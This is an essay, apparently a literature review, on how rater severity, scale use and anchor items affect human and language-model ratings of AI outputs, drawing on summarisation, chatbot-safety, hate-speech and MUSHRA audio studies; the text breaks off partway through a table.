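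The main argument for this position is measurement invariance. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) explains that if the data fit a Rasch model, a person's estimated ability does not depend on which raters or tasks the person was given. The person's total score also contains all the information needed to estimate that ability. In models with consistency values, the total score alone is not enough.

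Suppose Rater A gives output X a 5 and output Y a 3, while Rater B gives X a 3 and Y a 5. Both outputs total 8, so the Rasch model estimates the same quality for both. If a generalised model gives A a consistency of 2 and B a consistency of 1, A's scores count double, and X wins by 13 to 11. This weighting is sensible if B is erratic, but in an exam it would be hard to explain to the person who wrote Y.

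Uto and Ueno argue that real raters differ in consistency and that ignoring this makes the estimates less accurate. Their simulations support this argument, as does the improvement in predictions that Mignemi and colleagues found. But better predictions don't fully answer Linacre's objection that a model can describe a bad rater very well without making her scores a good measure of quality.

The Rasch approach also depends on finding scores that don't fit the model, usually with a statistic called infit. Infit compares how far a rater's scores are from the model's predictions with how far they should be by chance. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher one suggests erratic scoring. Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for identifying raters who stay in the middle of the scale, because it gave inconsistent results and could mislead when some criteria were much harder than others.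 Rater-specific thresholds measure this habit directly, and totals still contain all the information about quality.

For AI evaluation, accuracy probably matters more than being able to explain a score to the system that received it, which favours adding parameters when there is enough data. But a rater's consistency value can hide useful disagreement. If an expert catches mistakes that her colleagues miss, her scores will fit the consensus badly, so a generalised model may treat her as inconsistent and give her less weight. An analyst who investigates misfit would read the outputs she scored differently and find that she was right.

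## What have rater-effect models changed in evaluations of AI outputs?

Few evaluations of AI outputs have used many-facet Rasch models, and several of those covered only one system, so correction could not change a ranking. The main exception is Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of OpenAI's summarisation data, in which correction changed which systems ranked highest.

### Nineteen summarisers in a new order

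The 15 raters produced 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, 17 of which were language models. Four of the models had no training in summarising, nine were trained on example summaries, and four were trained on examples and also on human feedback, with rewards for the kind of summary people prefer.

Raters agreed only moderately, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 to 0.50. Weighted kappa measures agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

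Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ranked the sources by average score, by a Rasch-type model without rater terms, and by a many-facet model with a severity and separate thresholds for each rater. In the many-facet ranking, two of the AI models trained on human feedback moved to the top. They conclude that a developer who relies on plain averages might pick the wrong system.

The new order is believable because those two models were trained on people's preferences between summaries. But a faulty correction can also produce a believable order, and the way the researchers fitted the rater-effect model gives some reason for doubt.

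### Do the corrected values share a zero?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model 19 times, once for each source. They could not estimate a single model with a term for the source, which would have been the natural way to compare sources.

Scores determine only differences in quality and severity, so the analyst must choose a zero point for each of the 19 fits. If the analyst sets the average rater severity to zero in every fit, each source's quality is relative to the raters who scored that source.

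Suppose sources X and Y both deserve a 6. Rater A gives X a 6. Rater B is one point harsher than A and gives both sources a 5. Rater C is two points harsher than A and gives Y a 4. Fitting each source separately puts X at 5.5 and Y at 4.5, the same as the plain averages, and makes B look harsh on X and lenient on Y. A joint fit would find the sources equal because B gave both the same score. Separate fits can therefore correct for differences between raters within a source, but not for one source having a harsher panel than another.

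The estimated rater severities lay on both sides of zero for the models with no training in summarising. For one 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, the raters were estimated to be severe, and Rater 10 also stayed in the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish interpret this as harsh raters lowering a good model's scores. But ratings of one model alone can't show whether the panel is harsh on average or the model is weak, so the correction may have overstated the model's quality.

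Few summaries link the raters within each source, also. Only 371 summaries have two or more ratings, or about 20 per source if they are spread evenly. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 summaries that two raters share, so 20 is only slightly above the minimum. Where shared summaries don't connect the raters, the fit depends on the assumption that they saw equally good summaries.

### Why else might the ranking have moved?

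Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so their severity largely cancels out when sources are compared. In such a design, correcting for severity should barely change the ranking, and a large change needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is the conversion from points to logits. Suppose every summary from source X has a quality of 2 logits, while half of source Y's summaries have a quality of 4 and the other half 1. On the five-point scale from the earlier Rasch example, a rater of severity 0 would give X a higher average than Y, 4.48 to 4.40. In logits, Y has the higher average, 2.5 to 2. The order changes even though no rater was harsh, because the five-point scale compresses differences near its top and so understates how much better Y's best summaries are.

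Something like this probably happened in the OpenAI data, where most raters gave many 7s. Even without rater terms, the statistical model moved one of the models trained on human feedback up the ranking, so that part of the change can't be a correction for harsh raters. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much a developer values occasional excellence over steady quality.

Correcting for Rater 10's tendency to score near the middle of the scale could also legitimately change the order, by stretching the small differences between that rater's scores. To help separate these explanations, an analyst could compare the sources' plain averages using only the articles for which one rater scored all 19 summaries. Severity cancels out in that comparison, so if the two promoted models still trail, harsh raters do not explain their lower rank before correction.

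The paper also checks whether the four criteria measure a single quality, as the model assumes. Scores on the criteria rose and fell together, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. This supports the assumption, but raters would produce the same pattern if they let an overall impression shape every score (halo). Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results "a proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis", which seems right.

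### Large differences that change no ranking

Raters differ much more in severity when they judge chatbot safety. The DICES dataset contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a language model into unsafe answers, and all 123 raters judged every conversation. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues randomly sampled five raters and 100 conversations. They used six questions on topics such as bias and misinformation, with the answers "no", "unsure" and "yes" coded as 0, 1 and 2.

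The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a spread of 2.49. If a rater of severity 0 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, the rater at −0.83 picks the more harmful one 70% of the time, and the rater at 1.66 picks it 16% of the time.

The word "severity" is easy to misread here. The most "severe" rater is the one who gives the lowest scores, but a higher score means more harm, so this rater found almost no harm, while the most "lenient" rater objected most often. Anyone who reads the software's output without checking how the answers were coded could retrain the wrong person.

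All the conversations came from one language model, so the analysis could not change a ranking of systems. It could not change the order of the conversations either, because the same raters answered the same questions about every conversation. In that case, the basic Rasch estimate depends only on the total points, so it gives the same order as the raw totals. A range of 2.49 logits would matter a great deal if each conversation had gone to only one of the five raters, which is closer to how most developers collect ratings.

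It is also doubtful that one severity value describes these raters well. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 on whether the chatbot showed a political affiliation but only 0.03 on whether it broke policy guidelines. Two separate checks suggested that the six questions measure more than one thing. Yet each rater was fairly consistent, with infit between 0.89 and 1.16. Niu and colleagues point out that people may legitimately differ about what is harmful, and that the creators of DICES set out to record such differences. Correcting every rater to the average would then remove those differences from the data.

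In the analysis, "unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so evaluators could drop it from the scale or define it better.

### An AI tutor and two trained experts

At the other extreme, Shin, Li and colleagues, in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, found almost no difference in severity between two experts. The experts reviewed 249 exchanges between students on a C++ course and CodeHelp, a tutor built on a language model. Both judged whether each response met each of five criteria, giving 2,490 judgements in total. Their severities were −0.036 and +0.036, so the odds of a favourable judgement differed by only about 7%.

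The experts had trained on benchmark examples, scored 20 practice exchanges, discussed their disagreements and met again halfway through. This may be why they were equally harsh, although there was no untrained pair to compare them with. They still disagreed a fair amount about individual responses (kappas were low to moderate), and correcting for severity does not reduce that disagreement.

With only one tutor there was again no ranking to change, but the model did seem to change a conclusion about what the tutor does badly. Shin and colleagues report that it is weakest at diagnosing students' mistakes. The experts' own judgements point elsewhere:

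| Criterion | Expert 1 approved | Expert 2 approved | Model's estimate for an average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 53% | 51% | 22% |
| Locates the mistake | 54% | 48% | 22% |
| Offers relevant guidance | 41% | 39% | 54% |
| Guidance is accurate | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Next steps are correct | 83% | 87% | 89% |

Because both experts judged every response on every criterion, a basic Rasch model must rank the criteria by how often the experts approved them, which would make guidance the hardest. The main model adds a term for whether the student supplied enough information, and the estimates here are for students who did. Only about 5% of exchanges lacked enough information, too few to reverse the order, so an error in the coding or the published estimates seems more likely than a real correction. The discrepancy shows why analysts should compare a model's estimates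 with the raw percentages, especially when the design is complete and the two ought to agree.

Shin and colleagues also estimated how well different versions of their model would predict judgements left out of the fitting. The version with the information term did very slightly better than the one without it, by 2.45 log units over all 2,490 judgements. But every version included rater severity, so the comparison can't show whether modelling the raters helped.

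### When language models do the rating

Severity is not always the main difference between groups of raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared human and model ratings of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. The human raters were three experts and five crowd workers. The model raters were 17 freely downloadable language models with up to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. All raters scored coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

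The researchers fitted one many-facet model to the human scores and another to the language models' scores. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, but the correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three experts and the seven largest language models. Both many-facet models had already corrected for each rater's severity, so harsh crowd workers can't explain the lower correlation.

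Cong and colleagues then measured how far the actual scores for each summary and criterion were from those the rater-effect models predicted, as a sign of how hard the case was to judge. The correlation between people and language models on this measure was just 0.09. Language models had the most trouble with factual consistency, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them and 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, with 57% of cases counted as hard, compared with 35% for language models.

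An evaluator could use this to send some cases to people, although a classifier predicted which cases were easy for people and hard for language models only modestly better than chance. The paper reports neither the raters' severities nor a corrected ranking of the 16 systems, so it doesn't show whether correction would change any conclusion about the systems.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) reports a correction that changed a ranking. It reanalyses judgements by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, and combines direct comparisons of two answers with scores for single answers. The paper's statistical model has terms for a judge's severity and for its preference for longer answers, for answers in a particular position and for models from its own developer.

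The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so about one pair of chatbots in ten changed order. It is unclear whether the changes were improvements. GPT-4's estimated preference for its own developer's models was 0.41 logits, so removing it should lower those models, but they received the largest upward corrections. The terms for length and position might account for this, but the paper doesn't explain it, and the interval for the position effect includes zero.

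Katoch and colleagues tested their method in simulations with 30 invented models whose true order they knew. The method usually recovered that order from fewer comparisons than plain averages needed. This is evidence that it works when judges have the biases it assumes, but the simulations can't show that GPT-4's biases on MT-Bench take that form.

### Moving a human scale to new raters

Researchers can also use these models to test whether a scale that people have established still works when someone else does the rating. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this with a questionnaire about hate speech. Its ten questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing. More than 11,000 people had used the questionnaire to rate about 50,000 social media comments, and a Rasch analysis of their answers produced the human scale.

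Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the much weaker Llama 3.3, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale from these answers alone. The two scales put the comments in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. That is impressive, though comments that range from supportive to genocidal are easier to rank than the outputs of several good AI systems.

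The questions themselves did not transfer as well. Sachdeva and Boudol aligned the language models' scale with the human scale at a single question, about the comment's sentiment. If the language models interpreted that question differently from people, every other question would shift by the same amount, without changing the gaps between them. The gaps between the milder questions, about respect, attacks and insults, were similar on both scales. The questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale.

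Neither simple anchor correction could fix this, because a shift leaves the gaps between scores unchanged and a linear rescaling would stretch the mild end of the scale as much as the extreme end. About 88% of both people and language models agreed that a comment describing violence against disabled people was violent. But 75% of the people also judged it genocidal, while only 11% of the language models did, perhaps because their answers reflected a more literal reading of the question.

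Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the nine models on the human scale directly. They fixed the values of the questions and of 70 heavily rated comments at the human estimates, much as an evaluator would with anchor items, and then estimated each model's severity. All nine were more inclined than the median person to see signs of hate. GPT-5.4 was 0.18 logits below the human zero point, and GPT-OSS 120B was 0.76 below.

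Correcting each language model's ratings with a single severity would still adjust some questions too much and others too little. All nine models were even more likely to answer "yes" to the overall hate speech question than their severities implied, but they were generally less likely than implied to agree that a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal.

The severities also depended on the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to rate content as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. Across 33 language models, those with higher scores on a general capability index also tended to be less likely to rate content as hateful. An evaluator who replaces one model rater with a newer one should therefore measure the new model's severity,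 using the same question order as in the actual evaluation.

The study applies an existing scale to new raters, but people wrote all the comments, which came from the same collection used to establish the human scale.

### What would a convincing test look like?

The best-supported use of rater-effect models is finding unusual raters. The models identified Rater 10 in the OpenAI data and the rater in the DICES sample who saw almost no harm, and showed how each differed from the other raters, which an overall agreement figure can't do.

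There is evidence that correcting for rater effects can change rankings, but not that it makes them more accurate. The closest thing to a confirmed correction is in Zhang and Esposito's analysis of an AI job interviewer. Adjusting for reviewer severity revealed an improvement that the raw averages had hidden, and the first reviewer's scores alone showed the same improvement. However, that analysis used the simpler additive model and followed one system over time instead of ranking several.

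None of these evaluations tests whether rater terms improve predictions of held-out human judgements of AI outputs. An analyst could easily test this by hiding a tenth of the scores, fitting the model with and without rater terms, and comparing how well each version predicts the hidden scores. But better predictions would not necessarily mean better comparisons between systems, because knowing that a rater is harsh helps to predict her scores even if it reveals nothing about which system is better.

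New raters would provide stronger evidence. For the OpenAI data, each new rater could compare two summaries of the same article side by side, one by either of the two promoted models and one by a source that model overtook. If correction improved the ranking, the raters should usually prefer the promoted model's summary.

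## Do anchor items alter the ratings they are meant to correct?

Corrections based on anchor items use a rater's scores on the anchors as evidence of her usual standards. But she forms those standards partly from the items she sees, including the anchors. For example, a mediocre translation may look fairly good after a very bad one. When the other items a rater sees change the score she gives an item, the change is called a context effect.

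Whether anchors alter ratings depends largely on how evaluators present them. If evaluators mix unmarked anchors in with ordinary outputs, the rater scores them like anything else, and they influence her only as any other item in the set would. Evaluators can use those scores to measure her severity. They can also show her a marked anchor, such as a summary labelled as an example of a 4, to teach her how to use the scale. But they can't then use the same summary to measure her severity, because she may just repeat the 4.

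### Range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed the best-known theory of context effects, range-frequency theory. As Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, explains, a judgement is a compromise between an item's position in the range of the set and its rank in the set:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is how far up the range the item lies, from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. F is the share of the other items that are worse. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and a final step converts the judgement J to the rating scale.

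Suppose a rater scores an output of quality 60 as part of two different sets, with *w* = 0.5:

| | Weaker set | Stronger set |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities in the set | 20, 35, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 |
| Position in the range (R) | 40/60 = 0.67 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| Rank (F) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Judgement (J) | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The same output loses 2.6 points because it has better company.

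Parducci tested the theory by having people win small sums on cards and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group's prizes ran from 1 to 21 cents, with most near the top of that range, and the other's ran from 7 to 27 cents, with most near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents per card on average, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With *w* = 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5. It also predicts that raising half of the first group's 21-cent prizes to 30 cents would lower the average rating to 4.0, because every other prize would then look smaller.

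Adding an unmarked anchor changes the set in the same way. If evaluators add a poor anchor of quality 20 to the stronger set, the theory predicts that the rating of the output of quality 60 will rise from 2.2 to 3.5, because that output is no longer near the bottom. The predicted rating of an output of quality 90 rises only from 5.8 to 6.1, so the gap between the two outputs shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.6.

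In Knowles and Lo's translation data, intact sentences scored slightly lower after a damaged one, perhaps because raters had become suspicious of the whole document. The theory predicts the opposite, that a terrible item should raise the scores of the items near it. The theory also doesn't account for order, although raters may score the first few items cautiously, before they know the range.

### The MUSHRA listening test

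Audio engineers have studied the effect of anchors more closely than anyone else because their standard test depends on them. The radio section of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-R) defines this test, called MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor), in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

In each trial, a listener hears an original recording, labelled as the reference, and then rates several processed versions of it from 0 to 100, along with a hidden copy of the original and at least two hidden anchors. The standard anchors are muffled copies, one without the sound above 3.5 kHz and the other without the sound above 7 kHz. Analysts exclude listeners who score the hidden original below 90 in more than 15% of trials, or who score the 7 kHz anchor above 90 in more than 15% of trials.

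In a typical result from AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, the hidden original scores close to 100, the 7 kHz anchor about 50 and the 3.5 kHz anchor about 25. ITU-R expects suitable anchors to keep listeners' use of the scale stable, but warns that anchors "can affect the test results".

Anchors do not keep the scale fully stable. Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007), in *Potential Biases in MUSHRA Listening Tests*, varied the other versions in the test and found that scores shifted by up to 22% of the scale. The largest shifts came from changing how the versions were spaced between the best and the worst. Changing the range itself moved scores by up to 13%.

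In *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, Zieliński (2015) repeated the spacing test with 120 people who had never taken a listening test. Each rated a set of 11 versions of a jazz-rock excerpt. There were two sets, both containing the original and the two standard anchors, but the remaining versions were mostly clear in one set and mostly muffled in the other. The 7 kHz anchor scored 27.3 points lower in the clear set, a difference about as large as the usual gap between the two anchors.

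Range-frequency theory predicts almost exactly this. The best and worst versions were the same in both sets, so the anchor's position in the range did not change, but its rank did. Seven of the other ten versions were worse than the anchor in the muffled set, compared with two in the clear set. With *w* = 0.5, a change in rank from 0.7 to 0.2 should lower the anchor's rating by 25 points on a 100-point scale. Fixing both ends of the range with anchors therefore does not remove the effect of rank.

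Zieliński had suspected that listeners spread their scores out because MUSHRA places the sliders side by side, but showing one slider at a time did not help. Earlier tests with experienced listeners found smaller effects, of 22 and 17 points. This suggests that novices are more easily swayed, though the studies differed in other ways.

The simple anchor shift fits these results poorly. In Zieliński's experiment the discrepancy was largest in the middle of the scale and shrank towards the ends. An analyst who used the 7 kHz anchor to put the two groups on one scale would add 27 points to every score from the clear set, which would raise the original to well over 100. The 3.5 kHz anchor would give hardly any correction, and the average of the two corrections would be too small in the middle and too large at the ends. Several anchors at different levels would at least show that the discrepancy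 varies along the scale.

Descriptive labels don't solve the problem either. MUSHRA's scale has five equally spaced labels, from "bad" to "excellent". Researchers had suspected that these labels distort scores, because people may not see the steps between them as equal. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, Balyka and Zielinski (2025) had more than 120 inexperienced listeners rate two very uneven sets of recordings, on scales with and without the labels. The spacing of the recordings distorted the scale more than the labels did. In a review of such biases, Zielinski advises researchers not to conclude that a system is good just because its score falls next to "good". A detailed rubric might keep raters' standards more consistent than a single word does, but these experiments did not test one.

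### When the anchor changes

A standard anchor is a copy of the recording with everything above 3.5 kHz filtered out, which ruins a cymbal but does less damage to a deep voice. The anchor's quality therefore varies with the recording, and this may change how listeners score everything else. Schinkel-Bielefeld and Leschanowsky (2015), in *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener*, tested how far listeners move their scale when the anchor changes. Listeners judged partly relative to the anchor, moving their scale by up to 60% of the change in it, although experts' very similar scores on repeated tests had suggested that listeners might ignore it.

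Suppose the anchor deserves 30 in one test and 40 in the next, while a system deserves 70 in both. If listeners lower every score in the second test by 60% of the difference, or 6 points, the system gets 64. An analyst who trusts the raw scores will conclude that the system has become 6 points worse. An analyst who assumes that listeners judge everything relative to the anchor will add back the full 10 points and get 74, which is 4 points too high.

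Adding 6 points would be right in this example, but 60% is an upper limit. If the listeners had not shifted their ratings at all, the raw score would already be 70 and the correction would overshoot by 6. Adding 3 points would limit the error to 3 points either way, which is still more than the difference between many good systems. Schinkel-Bielefeld and Leschanowsky warn that even a 5-point change in the anchor makes scores from different tests difficult to compare.

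If the analyst knew that the second anchor deserved 40, she could recover the exact shift by comparing 40 with the 34 that listeners would have given it. This is why consensus values are useful. But those values also come from raters who scored the anchors among other items, and a different set of items might have produced different values. It seems safest to collect consensus values with the anchors mixed into the kind of work that later raters will do. It also seems safest to measure a rater's severity this way, because anchor scores from a separate batch reflect the context of that batch and may not apply to the rater's ordinary work.

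Changing the anchor can also change which system scores higher. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) tested four codecs, programs that compress speech, in a version of MUSHRA that shows one system at a time next to an anchor and the original. Replacing a poor anchor with a better one lowered the codecs' scores and widened the gaps between three of them, much as range-frequency theory would predict. But it also moved Stablecodec from below ESC to above it. When Lechler and Balić repeated the test with the poor anchor, Stablecodec again scored below ESC.

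They suspect that the kind of distortion in the poor anchor was responsible. However, Stablecodec also did worse in a test with no anchor on the screen, so the cause is unclear. ITU-R recommends anchors whose faults resemble those of the systems under test, and *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) reports that matching the faults made ratings more consistent. For text, if the systems make subtle factual errors, this would mean using an anchor with similar errors rather than one with broken grammar.

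### Telling raters which item is the anchor

MUSHRA's anchors have no labels on the screen, but listeners often learn about them in training. Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, tested whether hearing the word "anchor" in training affects ratings. They gave two groups of eight students the same training with the same sounds, but the trainer used the word with only one group.

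The test included the usual two muffled anchors. In some trials, muffling was also the fault under test, so the anchors were just two more levels of muffling. In others, the anchors stood out because the other recordings had different faults. The students who had heard the word scored the anchors more than 10 points lower in those trials, placing them at the bottom of the scale and everything else above them. The other students and a group of 26 experts scored the anchors about the same in both kinds of trial.

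Groups of eight are small, and the experts' results suggest that experience protects against the effect. But this kind of change would mislead an anchor correction. Suppose a rater scores the anchors 10 points lower because she knows what they are. The correction treats her as 10 points too harsh and raises all her other scores, which were never too low. If she has also scored the other items higher, as these students did, the correction adds to that error. The students still told good recordings from bad ones as well as before, so an evaluator who checked only their rankings would miss the change.

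Labelling an excellent example also affects ratings. In *Comparison of Hedonic and Quality Rating Scales for Perceptual Evaluation*, Zacharov, Volk and Stegenborg-Andersen (2017) ran MUSHRA listening tests with anchors and a declared reference, with anchors but no declared reference, and with neither. Declaring a reference changed listeners' use of the scale the most.

Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, found the same kind of effect in computer-generated speech, using 492 listeners in Hindi and Tamil. In the standard test, listeners knew which sample was the human recording, and a hidden copy of it scored well above every system. In another version, the researchers kept the hidden copy but no longer identified the recording:

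| | Best system | Human recording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, recording identified | 67.7 | 84.2 | 16.5 |
| Hindi, not identified | 68.8 | 76.4 | 7.6 |
| Tamil, recording identified | 71.4 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
| Tamil, not identified | 76.6 | 78.7 | 2.1 |

The smaller gaps are probably more accurate, because listeners who compared the best systems with the recordings, without knowing which was which, rated them about equal. When listeners know which sample is the reference recording, they seem to score similarity to it as well as quality, so a synthetic voice loses points for pausing in different but equally natural places.

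Varadhan and colleagues also conclude that a good anchor lowers the other systems' scores while a poor one has no effect, and they see merit in leaving anchors out. They compared a good anchor in Hindi, which scored 70.8 and beat all three systems, with a poor anchor in Tamil, which scored 20.1. This evidence is weaker because the listeners and voices also differed between the languages, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the anchor's.

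*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 77 crowd workers rated replies from three chatbots far weaker than current ones. The workers could use any number they liked. Some also saw a standard reply with a stated value of 100 for both readability and coherence.

Workers who saw the standard reply gave higher ratings than those who did not, averaging 72.9 versus 58.9 when both criteria were on one screen and 69.0 versus 61.3 when each had its own screen. Agreement between workers also rose in three of four comparisons. The largest rise was for coherence on its own screen, from 0.15 to 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on readability fell slightly when it had its own screen.

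Santhanam and colleagues interpret these results as anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. But raters with no fixed scale need some unit, and telling them that a reply is worth 100 supplies one, so some of the effect may come from raters using the scale as instructed. The researchers also note that they can't separate the number's influence from the text's. Showing other workers the same reply with a value of 50 would help, because a pull towards the number and a better understanding of the scale would then affect the ratings differently.

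### What anchors still do within one test

The main defence of anchors is that they can reduce differences between raters in the same test, even if they don't make separate tests comparable. If all raters see the same anchors and outputs, they share the same context, so the remaining differences between them are mostly in severity, scale use and disagreement. Context is also less of a problem here because, in range-frequency theory, an item's position in the range and its rank both rise with its quality. The other items can therefore stretch or squeeze the gaps between a rater's scores but can't reverse their order.

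In *A Large-Scale Database and Predictive Model of Listener-Rated Ease of Speech Understanding*, a 2026 study of hearing aids, listeners rate recordings at home on their own headphones or speakers, so listening conditions vary a lot. Two of the six items on every screen are hidden anchors, which the researchers use to put each listener's scores on a common scale.

The defence is weaker when raters see different outputs, as they do in most evaluations of AI text. Suppose one rater scores the weaker set from the earlier example and another, equally severe, scores the stronger set. The first rater gives the output of quality 60 a score of 4.8. The second gives an output of quality 70 a score of 3.4, so the worse output scores 1.4 points higher.

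Adding two unmarked anchors, of quality 20 and 100, to both sets gives the sets the same range, and the theory then predicts a score of about 4.2 for each output. The anchors remove nearly all of the false lead but don't restore the true one, because the outputs' ranks still depend on the rest of each set. More shared items would make the ranks more alike, and so would giving every rater a similar mix of systems, which requires no extra anchors.

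Context effects remain when anchors are left out, because the other outputs still provide a context. *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a model that separates the sounds in a recording, uses a rating procedure designed to avoid depending on anchors and a reference, but it cautions that the other samples on the screen still influence the scores. An anchor at least lets evaluators hold one part of the context constant.

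In Lechler and Balić's version of MUSHRA, each listener hears one system alongside only the anchor and the original, so a rival system can't affect its score. Lechler and Balić rescale the results so that the anchor and the original have fixed values. In one experiment with four codecs, the rescaled scores differed by at most 0.53 points from those of a standard MUSHRA test in which listeners heard all four together. In another, the largest difference was 3.38 points. The rescaling forces the two tests to agree only on the anchor and the original, so the close match on the codecs is evidence that a fixed context can make separate tests comparable.

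It works only while the anchor stays the same, as the reversal of Stablecodec and ESC shows. Lechler and Balić also recommend choosing an anchor and a reference just outside the expected range of quality, which gets harder over a long series of tests if the systems keep improving.

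## Do anchors still work when outputs are better than all of them?

Anchor items reveal how a rater scores work of the same quality as the anchors. But systems improve, and anchors that once ran from terrible to excellent may end up below everything the evaluators now want to compare. This can happen even on familiar tasks, such as translating an article or reading a sentence aloud. (Outputs of an unfamiliar kind raise further problems.)

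### Beyond the best anchor

Suppose a rater scores several anchors with a consensus value of 1 and several with a consensus value of 3, and her average at each level has a standard error of 0.2. The analyst draws a straight line through the two averages to predict how she would score work of any other quality. At 2, halfway between the anchors, the prediction is the mean of the two averages, so their errors partly cancel:

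error at 2 = √(0.5² × 0.2² + 0.5² × 0.2²) = 0.14

At 5, the prediction is twice the upper average minus the lower one, which magnifies the errors:

error at 5 = √(2² × 0.2² + 1² × 0.2²) = 0.45

Reducing the error at 5 to 0.14 would take ten times as many anchors at the same two levels. Finding some anchors that deserve a 5 would take much less work.

A simple shift has a random error of only 0.14 at every level, but errors from how a rater uses the scale grow as outputs move beyond the anchors. Suppose a rater gives an average of 1.2 to the anchors worth 1 and 2.8 to the anchors worth 3. Her shift is zero, so the correction leaves her scores unchanged, yet the same habit would lead her to give 4.4 to an output worth 5.

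Extrapolation adds little error to a comparison of two strong outputs scored by the same rater, because the error in her line affects both almost equally. If the outputs are half a point apart, the error in the predicted difference is 0.07. The problem is greater when the analyst compares her scores with a colleague's, since each rater's line has its own error.

All these figures assume that the line stays straight above the highest anchor. It may not, because a rater may forgive a clumsy phrase in a translation full of mistakes but mark it down heavily when nothing else is wrong. That habit won't show in her scores for anchors at 1 and 3, however many of them she rates.

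### When everything gets full marks

If a rater gives every strong output the top score, no correction that uses only the rater and the score can recover their order, because it gives them all the same corrected score.

Suppose a rater is one point too lenient and gives the anchors 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 3. Two new outputs deserve 4.2 and 4.8. She would give them 5.2 and 5.8, but the scale stops at 5, so both get a 5. The analyst then subtracts one point, leaving both at 4. This correction is right for the anchors, but it leaves both outputs too low and can't recover the difference between them. A rater who was one point too harsh would have given 3.2 and 3.8, which the analyst could have corrected perfectly, so harsh raters are more informative than lenient ones near the top of the scale.

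Translation scores are already close to the top of the scale. *In the Blind* took the translation that human raters scored highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT's 2025 evaluation. These translations averaged 94.2 out of 100, and 98.9 for English to Simplified Chinese. Picking the highest of many scores favors scores that were high by chance, so typical translations by the best systems scored lower. Still, a system that improved on the best of these translations could score almost no higher.

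A tie near the top of a scale is therefore hard to interpret. *DelightfulTTS* (2021) reports that the best system in the 2021 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition, got naturalness scores that were not significantly different from those of human speech. Listeners may have found the two equally natural, or the five-point scale may have had no room to show a difference.

*MuLanTTS* (2023) reports that Microsoft's system averaged 4.3 on the five-point scale in the 2023 competition, compared with 4.4 for the human recording. In the competition's MUSHRA test, with scores expressed from 0 to 1, the system got 0.75 and the recording got 0.94. The five-point test probably hid part of the gap, but the MUSHRA gap of 0.19 may be an overestimate, since Varadhan and colleagues found that identifying the human recording widens the gap.

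Harder tasks can move scores away from the ceiling. For the 2025 WMT evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues used a model to predict how hard each news article, social media thread and speech transcript would be to translate, and kept the hardest. The average of 94.2 comes from this test, so harder texts did not move the very best translations away from the ceiling. Harder texts also complicate comparisons between years, since a system can score lower simply because the texts changed.

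### Good systems in better company

When systems improve, raters may stretch their scale to fit whatever they hear instead of giving more top scores. This tendency is called range-equalising bias, and it is closely related to the range part of Parducci's range-frequency theory. The best-documented case is speech synthesis, where the evidence comes mostly from tests of systems that are now old.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a listening test of 187 sources, mostly speech synthesis and voice conversion systems, with some natural speech. They kept roughly the best half and had new listeners rate those sources' samples from 1 to 5. They repeated this with ever smaller top groups, down to 11 sources, five of which were human speech. No listener took part in more than one of the new tests.

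| Sources in the test | Ratings per source | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 2 | – |
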